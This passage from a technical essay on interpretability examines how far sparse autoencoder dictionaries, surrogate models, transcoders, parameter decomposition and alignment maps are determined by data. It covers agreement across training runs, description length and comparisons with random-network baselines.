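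The dictionary with completely random directions is better evidence. Half of its 340 million parameters were never trained, yet its latents identified concepts almost as accurately as those of the fully trained dictionary. That test uses only the latents' strengths, which come from the trained encoder, so a high score doesn't measure the quality of the directions. The random encoder reached 63.8% because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

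Heap and colleagues built a computational null by randomising the network instead of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), they found that dictionaries for random and trained transformers had similar interpretability scores. Random layers preserve information about words, so a latent that fires on legal vocabulary is easy to describe even if the network learned nothing about law. More text could make such a dictionary more stable without making it more informative about what the network learned in training.

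### Agreement between training runs

If the data determined the dictionary, training it twice should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries on the same activations and changing only the random starting weights. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. TopK dictionaries agreed less across runs than older ones that penalise the sum of the latents' activation strengths.

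The low agreement might mean that most of the latents are arbitrary, or that the network has more features than the dictionary can hold. If each run found 131,000 real features at random from a pool of about 440,000, two runs would share only 30% of them, even though every latent was real. However, the artificial tests suggest that training strongly favours common features, so two runs drawing on the same pool should share much more than 30%.

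Latents may also contribute by moving slowly away from their random starting directions. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' training runs, the dictionary explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training, compared with 86% at the end, but most latents still pointed close to where they started. If two latents from different runs each kept a similarity of 0.8 with unrelated starting directions and otherwise pointed entirely towards the same feature, their similarity with each other would be only 0.36. A researcher comparing them would probably count them as different latents.

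High agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the latents are right. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, every run that minimises the error with one active latent will produce $f_1+f_2$. Agreement can show that the data and the training method together determine an answer, but that answer may come mostly from the method.

### The cost of a dictionary in bits

Description length offers another way to ask how large a dictionary the data can justify. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the dictionary as a code for activations. For each token, the sender names the active latents and transmits their strengths. With $k$ active latents out of $m$ and $B$ bits per strength, this takes at most about

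$$k\,(B+\log_2 m)\ \text{bits}.$$

With a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, encoding each token's activation takes 1,405 bits. Encoding all 768 numbers in the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

They also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text, and give its cost as 13,993 bits. They multiply the two terms in the brackets, but the formula adds them, so the correct total is about 2,006 bits. Even this overstates the cost, because a latent is needed only for texts that occur in the data. With 500 million training tokens, naming one of 500 million latents takes 29 bits. Judged by cost per token alone, a dictionary that copies its data would easily beat the others.

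Copying each token into its own latent requires a long description because the receiver needs the decoder's directions as well as the latents' strengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the decoder because the description length of a fixed decoder becomes negligible as the dataset grows. But a dictionary that adds a latent for each token needs another 768 numbers every time, so the decoder's description length per token never falls.

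For the Gemma dictionary, naming 160 of 73,728 latents takes

$$\log_2\binom{73{,}728}{160} \approx 1{,}641\ \text{bits}$$

per token. At 7 bits each, the strengths add 1,120. The decoder has about 170 million numbers, which take 2.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. How much this adds per token depends on the number of tokens that share it.

| Tokens | Naming latents (bits per token) | Strengths (bits per token) | Decoder (bits per token) |
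|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,641 | 1,120 | 2,718 |
| 10 million | 1,641 | 1,120 | 272 |
| 500 million | 1,641 | 1,120 | 5 |

The decoder is the largest part of the message with a million tokens but hardly matters with 500 million. Description length then gives almost no reason to make the dictionary smaller, except that a smaller dictionary needs fewer bits to identify each latent.

This doesn't mean that the dictionary compresses well. It explains 85.2% of the variance, so a fair comparison should allow the same error when sending the activation directly. Information theory implies that the best code for doing so needs at most

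$$2{,}304\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{0.148}\approx 3{,}175\ \text{bits}.$$

The dictionary takes 2,761 bits per token, excluding the decoder, so it saves at most 414 bits per token and needs at least 6.6 million tokens to offset the bits used for the decoder. The true saving is probably smaller, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a direct code can exploit this. A better code for the strengths would increase the saving, but it is still far less than a comparison with uncompressed activations suggests.

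Description length can also be a better criterion than sparsity for some choices between dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features, A and B. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Sparsity always favours the three-latent version because it has fewer active latents on average, even when the two-latent version has the shorter description.

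| Tokens with both features | Two latents (bits per token) | Three latents (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.86 |

If the features are independent, the shorter code has a separate latent for each. If they often occur together, the shorter code adds a latent for the combination, which the network may or may not represent separately.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths that had the same reconstruction error on test data. The widest autoencoder's latents resembled whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest one's resembled small fragments. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The result is encouraging, but people judged by eye that the strokes were meaningful, and the images are far simpler than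 a language model's activations.

Fel and colleagues add the bits needed to encode the remaining error to the message and divide the decoder's bits among the tokens. They also group directions into blocks, so that naming one block selects several directions. If the Gemma dictionary had 24,576 blocks of three and 53 were active, naming them would take about 542 bits instead of 1,641. The restriction might increase the reconstruction error, which would then take more bits to encode. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, the shortest codes used blocks of two to four directions. Even blocks with 16 directions used only about three on average.

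### Dictionaries that are useful without being unique

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be the only correct one. A latent can suggest a hypothesis about a network, which researchers can test by intervening, even if another training run wouldn't have produced the same latent. The soft-frozen dictionary arguably supports this defence, because edits with it worked as well as edits with the trained dictionary even though its directions can't match the network's features closely. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries rather than as a reason to stop using them.

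The usefulness of dictionaries is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. For instance, probes built on dictionary latents did not consistently outperform ordinary probes in the comparison on 113 datasets.

The defence also covers only some claims. If a researcher finds a latent for deceptive text and shows that it affects the model's answers, the finding doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary. But concluding that the model doesn't represent deception because no latent for it was found requires a nearly complete dictionary. Three of the four autoencoders missed more than 90% of the features in the artificial test with unequal frequencies, so a missing latent is very weak evidence of a missing feature. Counts of a model's features have a similar problem, since they would change with the dictionary's width or sparsity.

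A more ambitious defence is that better constraints could restore recovery. TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, which shows that changing the constraint can make a very large difference. Fel and colleagues provide another example. They made artificial activations by adding up points from lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, then matched each shape to one unit of the dictionary and measured how much of the shape's variance that unit reproduced. Their block dictionaries scored 0.93 to 0.97, close to the best possible 0.99, while a TopK autoencoder scored 0.53. But they designed the blocks for data of this kind. The result shows that the right constraint helps, but researchers still have to find out which constraint is right for a given network.

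Constraints also reduce the data a guarantee needs. Gribonval and colleagues consider dictionaries in which each latent combines only $s$ directions from a fixed list. With a list of 2,304 directions and $s = 20$, the Gemma dictionary's directions would have about 1.5 million free parameters instead of 170 million. Their bound at 500 million independent tokens would fall from 7.5 to about 1, which still guarantees nothing because the loss is at most 0.5.

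### Separating a shortage of data from a poor constraint

Researchers could find out how much additional data help by training pairs of dictionaries on 50 million, 500 million and 5 billion tokens, keeping the width and the number of active latents fixed. The two dictionaries in each pair would start from different random weights. At each size, the dictionaries in one pair would train on the same documents, and those in another pair would train on separate documents.

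If a shortage of data causes the disagreement, the pair trained on the same documents should agree more than the pair trained on separate documents. This difference should shrink as the number of tokens grows, with both pairs approaching full agreement. If the training objective leaves the directions undetermined, agreement should be poor and about equal in both pairs, even after their error on new documents stops falling. The comparison should group latents by the number of separate documents in which they fire, because rare latents may lack enough data even when common ones have it.

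Agreement alone can't show that the latents are correct, so the experiment also needs features that are known in advance. Researchers could choose 1,000 random directions and add each to the network's real activations at a known rate, from one token in a thousand to one in a million. A direction added to one token in a million would appear about 50 times in the smallest dataset and 5,000 times in the largest. They should also add pairs of directions that usually occur together, and circular features that no single direction can represent.

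More text is worth adding if the rare single directions appear as the data grow. If, even at 5 billion tokens, the pairs stay merged and the circles break up differently in every run, researchers would do better to change the constraint.

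## How flexible a surrogate model can be before its fit means little

Someone fitting a surrogate model can often choose which interventions to test, such as deleting particular words from a prompt, switching off certain attention heads or swapping certain activations. With well-chosen interventions, they can fit more parameters than they have observations, provided that most of the parameters are close to zero. But a surrogate flexible enough to do the task itself may fit even a network that never learned the task.

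### Finding a few active terms with few queries

Suppose a surrogate predicts an output as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, each either present or absent. In each query, we choose which inputs are present and record the output. This gives one equation, so an unrestricted linear fit needs $d$ queries.

If only one of 1,024 inputs matters, 11 queries are enough to find it and its weight. One query includes every input and gives the weight. For the other ten, number the inputs from 0 to 1,023 in binary, and let query $k$ include every input whose $k$-th digit is 1. The output is zero exactly when the $k$-th digit of the input that matters is 0, so the ten outputs give that input's number. Testing one input at a time could take more than a thousand queries.

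With $s$ active inputs, there are $\binom{d}{s}$ possible sets, and

$$s\log_2\frac{d}{s} \;\le\; \log_2\binom{d}{s} \;\le\; s\log_2\frac{ed}{s}.$$

If each output supplies only a few bits of information, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $s\log(d/s)$. For $s = 100$ active inputs among $d = 50{,}000$, $s\log_2(d/s)$ is about 900.

Random queries come within a constant factor of this limit. If two surrogates with $s$ terms each agree on every query, their difference has at most $2s$ terms and is zero on every query. A modest multiple of $s\log(d/s)$ random queries will usually rule out any such nonzero difference, so only one surrogate with $s$ terms can fit. The lasso can then find it without trying every set of $s$ terms. If the outputs are noisy, it finds a close approximation. Sparsity no longer reduces the number of queries needed when many terms are active.

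### Predicting the effect of training images

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted surrogates of this kind to the whole process of training an image classifier. The surrogate for one test image has a weight for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. It predicts the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, given only a list of the images used in training. Each query therefore requires training a new network.

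They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images, which took about a week on a machine with eight GPUs. They used the same networks to fit the surrogates for all 10,000 test images. The surrogates have 500 million weights in total, but the independent units are the 300,000 networks.

An unpenalised fit to all 300,000 networks, or six per weight, had a higher error on new subsets than a tuned lasso fitted to 10,000, or one for every five weights. Training is noisy, and the formula for Gaussian inputs suggests that an unpenalised fit would add about $50{,}000/250{,}000 = 0.2$ times the noise variance to the error. The lasso avoids most of this added error by setting many weights to zero, which would work badly if every training image mattered about equally.

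On new random halves, the tuned surrogates' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outputs, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. Some of that correlation must come from pooling easy and hard test images, although Ilyas and colleagues also found a strong correlation for individual images.

In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images at a time from the full training set. They picked some sets by their weights in the surrogate and others by unrelated measures of similarity or influence. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96. They also used the surrogates to find training images whose removal should make the classifier get a given test image wrong. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer was predicted to be enough. Retraining confirmed the predicted error for over 90% of the 300. These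 results are strong evidence that the 50,000 weights describe real effects, because the weights were not fitted to removals of this kind.

### Interactions between words

A surrogate with one weight per word can't describe how a language model scores a phrase like "never fails to impress". Suppose the model scores it $+1$ for positive sentiment, deleting either "never" or "fails" changes the score to $-1$, and deleting both restores it to $+1$. The surrogate can do no better than predict 0 for all four versions.

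Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore give every set of words its own term. If $S$ is the set of words kept in a prompt of $n$ words, the output is

$$f(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over all $2^n$ sets and $F(T)$ is the strength of the interaction among the words in $T$. In the example, $F(\{\text{never},\text{fails}\}) = 1$ and every other term is zero.

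SPEX finds the large terms with a method borrowed from error-correcting codes. It uses three groups of masks (patterns of deleted words), and each group sorts the interactions into 256 bins, so that a bin usually contains at most one strong interaction. Shifted versions of the masks then change that interaction's sign in a pattern that identifies its words, much as the ten queries identified one input out of 1,024. The total is about

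$$3\times 2^8\times 5\log_2 n$$

queries, or 25,000 for 100 words. There are 79 million possible interactions of up to five words among 100, so an unrestricted fit would need about 3,000 times as many queries.

That is still a lot of computing to explain one output on one prompt. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced it about tenfold by using another regularity. A strong interaction among several words usually comes with strong interactions among smaller sets of the same words. The method fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs on random masks, converts the trees into interaction terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full conversion. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ words, which is 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 words, and describe the $n\log n$ rule as a heuristic.

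On held-out masks, ProxySPEX predicted a share of the output's variance about 15% to 25% higher than a lasso with one weight per word did. With more queries, the lasso stopped improving and ProxySPEX's lead grew. SPEX, which searches for interactions without assuming that smaller ones accompany them, was competitive with the lasso only at the larger query budgets. Interaction terms therefore improved the predictions only when the method had enough queries to find them.

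The assumption about smaller sets can also fail. In the "never fails" example, neither word has a term of its own, so a decision tree gains nothing by splitting on either word first. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their method does worse on sparse functions of this kind.

Another limitation is that a surrogate could be accurate on random masks but wrong about the full review with one word missing. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so virtually every mask of a 256-word review keeps between 100 and 156 words. Butler and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by using the surrogate to choose words to delete from the complete input. On average, deleting those words changed the output over 20% more than deleting the words chosen by the lasso.

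Some studies report that interactions are sparse without showing that a few queries could find them. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduced a model's outputs on masked inputs with little error. But calculating every interaction exactly for an input of $n$ words requires the outputs for all $2^n$ ways of masking it, and 3% of $2^n$ is 31 terms for 10 words and 31,457 for 20. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which sparsity should hold, including that interactions above some size must be zero and that masking more words must weaken the average output steadily but not too sharply.

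The same methods work on parts of the network. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for school mathematics. It fitted a surrogate with one term for each of the model's 1,024 heads to 300 evaluations. Switching off the five heads it found reduced accuracy about as much as switching off five that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations, although ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads and had a tenth of its usual budget. Including pairs of heads would have added 523,776 candidate terms. Leaving them out is reasonable for this purpose, but a surrogate without them can't represent a head that takes over when another is missing.

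### Surrogates that replace parts of the network

A *cross-layer transcoder* replaces every MLP in a transformer at once. It has $m$ latents in each of $L$ layers. Each latent reads the activation at its own layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A latent in the first layer therefore has $L$ output directions, and one in the last layer has a single output direction. Leaving out biases, the number of parameters is

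$$\underbrace{mdL}_{\text{reading}} + \underbrace{md\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}}_{\text{writing}} = md\,\frac{L(L+3)}{2}.$$

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers of width 2,304. With 16,384 latents per layer, the counts are as follows.

| Model | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 |
| Its MLPs alone | 1.7 |
| A separate transcoder for each layer | 2.0 |
| A cross-layer transcoder | 14.2 |

The cross-layer transcoder has more than eight times as many parameters as the MLPs it replaces. Even with only 2,000 latents per layer, which is fewer than the number of activation dimensions, it would have slightly more parameters than the MLPs.

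This count overstates how much text the fit needs. Once the latents' strengths are fixed, each coordinate of the last layer's output is fitted separately as a linear function of the same $26\times 16{,}384 = 425{,}984$ strengths, so predicting more coordinates doesn't require more tokens. A training set of 500 million tokens has over a thousand tokens per strength.

The larger risk is that the transcoder fits well through a mechanism the network doesn't use. Suppose layer 1 detects A, layer 2 computes B from A, and layer 3 computes C from B. If B follows A everywhere in the training text, a single latent in layer 1 can write both B and C directly. This reconstructs every MLP output perfectly and incurs a smaller penalty on active latents, because one latent replaces three. More text of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the network computes C differently. But if a researcher blocks B in the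 network, C disappears, while the transcoder still predicts it.

### Splitting the network's own weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's existing weights instead of imitating their outputs. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes a version that writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C}u_cv_c^\top.$$

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that dictionary methods treat each layer's weights as a black box and reveal more about the structure of the data than about the model's computation.

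Requiring the parts to add up to $W$ still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing them. Splitting a $768\times 768$ matrix into 768 parts takes 1.18 million numbers, while matching the original weights gives only 590,000 equations. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of one part along each axis, and any rotated pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. When every part is left in place, any such split reproduces the network by construction, so this agreement is not evidence for one split over another.

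The evidence has to come from removing parts. During training, small MLPs estimate how necessary each part is for a given input. The method then removes random amounts of the less necessary parts and adjusts the split so that the output changes as little as possible and each input needs few parts. The MLPs are also fitted, so counting only the weights understates the number of fitted parameters.

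In one test, Goodfire used a toy network that represents five features, only a few active at once, as directions in a two-dimensional space. The method began with 20 parts, kept one for each of the five directions and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. Two parts would have been enough to reproduce the weights, because a matrix acting on a two-dimensional space has rank at most 2. The evidence for five features came from removing parts on different inputs. The result is encouraging, but Goodfire tested the method only on toy models with known mechanisms, and the method still needed another step to group the parts into complete mechanisms.

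### Maps that can match any algorithm

A researcher can also propose an algorithm and look for its steps in the network's activations. An *alignment map* links the two. It is an invertible function $\phi$ that converts an activation into new coordinates, with a block for each intermediate value of the algorithm. Researchers test the map with interchange interventions like those of Méloux and colleagues, but swap a block of the new coordinates instead of neurons and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The map's accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

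Most researchers require the map $\phi$ to be linear, usually an orthogonal matrix. The effect of swapping a block of $k$ coordinates then depends only on the $k$-dimensional subspace the block covers. Specifying that subspace takes $k(d-k)$ numbers, where $d$ is the width. For a single coordinate at width 768, that is 767 numbers, so such a map is about as flexible as a linear probe.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method can confirm any algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

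- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every swap, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs or from earlier swaps of this kind.

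The likely reason is that, under these assumptions, every input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can identify the input and set the new coordinates to the values the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the new combination of coordinates into an activation that produces the required output, and by assumption one exists. The map is then a lookup table for the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting.

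Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps, since maps of this kind can exist without being learnable. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With a linear map, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the first layer of the trained network much better than the third. A nonlinear map removed this difference between layers, and it reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. But neither kind of map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. They think this was because the map was still too small.

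The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout training and even before it began, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

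The random networks can't do the task, so the map must be supplying much of the computation. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

Researchers can rule out a lookup table by restricting the map before they see the results, as most already do by using linear maps. But this restriction assumes something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, they suggest examining the trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, as others have done for probes. In their own results, the largest model needed simpler and simpler maps as training progressed. The size of the smallest map that works may therefore be more informative than the accuracy of the largest one. Even a linear map can mislead, since it sometimes scored higher than the network's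 own accuracy on the task.

Another reply is that a real alignment should hold in situations the map wasn't trained on. The nearly perfect scores on random networks came from held-out sentences, so testing on new examples from the same source wasn't enough to expose the problem. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, test accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to determine their order.

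### Transfer to another model

Researchers sometimes study an open model because they can't see inside the closed one they care about. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, call the open model a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to the closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. They measured how well one model's log-odds for "true" predicted another's, and how well the two models agreed on the effect of deleting each sentence of the prompt. Both measures are given as the median $r^2$ over pairs of models.

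| Prompts | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the agreement in the first row comes from both models giving the right answer. Within a single answer, most of the gap between the two measures disappears. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, agreement fell to 0.168, far below the achievable maximum, which they estimated from repeated measurements at 0.913 or higher.

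Similar attention patterns didn't guarantee similar responses to deletions either. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variance in how another responded to deletions.

An open model can still be a useful surrogate for some prompts. When Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended strongly on one sentence of the passage, Qwen correctly identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap. In the other cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

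Overfitting can't explain these agreements, because none of the open models' parameters were fitted to the closed models. Transfer therefore tests how widely an explanation applies. If a surrogate fitted to one network fails on another, the surrogate may have overfitted, or the two networks may work differently.

### Whether the extra freedom was earned

New interventions on the original network are a better test of extra parameters. They should differ in kind from those used in fitting, because a flexible surrogate can learn both the network and the pattern of the interventions. For a cross-layer transcoder, a researcher could block an intermediate step and check whether later outputs change as predicted. A map trained on swaps of single values should predict the effect of swapping two values at once.

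A high score on new interventions isn't enough if a simpler surrogate does equally well, or if the flexible one does equally well on a random network. Let $A$ be accuracy on the new interventions. The gain from extra freedom is then

$$\big(A_{\text{flexible}}-A_{\text{simple}}\big)_{\text{trained}} - \big(A_{\text{flexible}}-A_{\text{simple}}\big)_{\text{random}}.$$

A clearly positive value would mean that training put something into the network that only the flexible surrogate can describe. For the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the value would be negative if computed from accuracy on held-out sentences, because the nonlinear map had a large advantage over the linear one on the random model and almost none on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, where both were nearly perfect. When the simple surrogate is already close to perfect on the trained network, the value can't be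 clearly positive, and a researcher would need harder interventions to justify the larger map.
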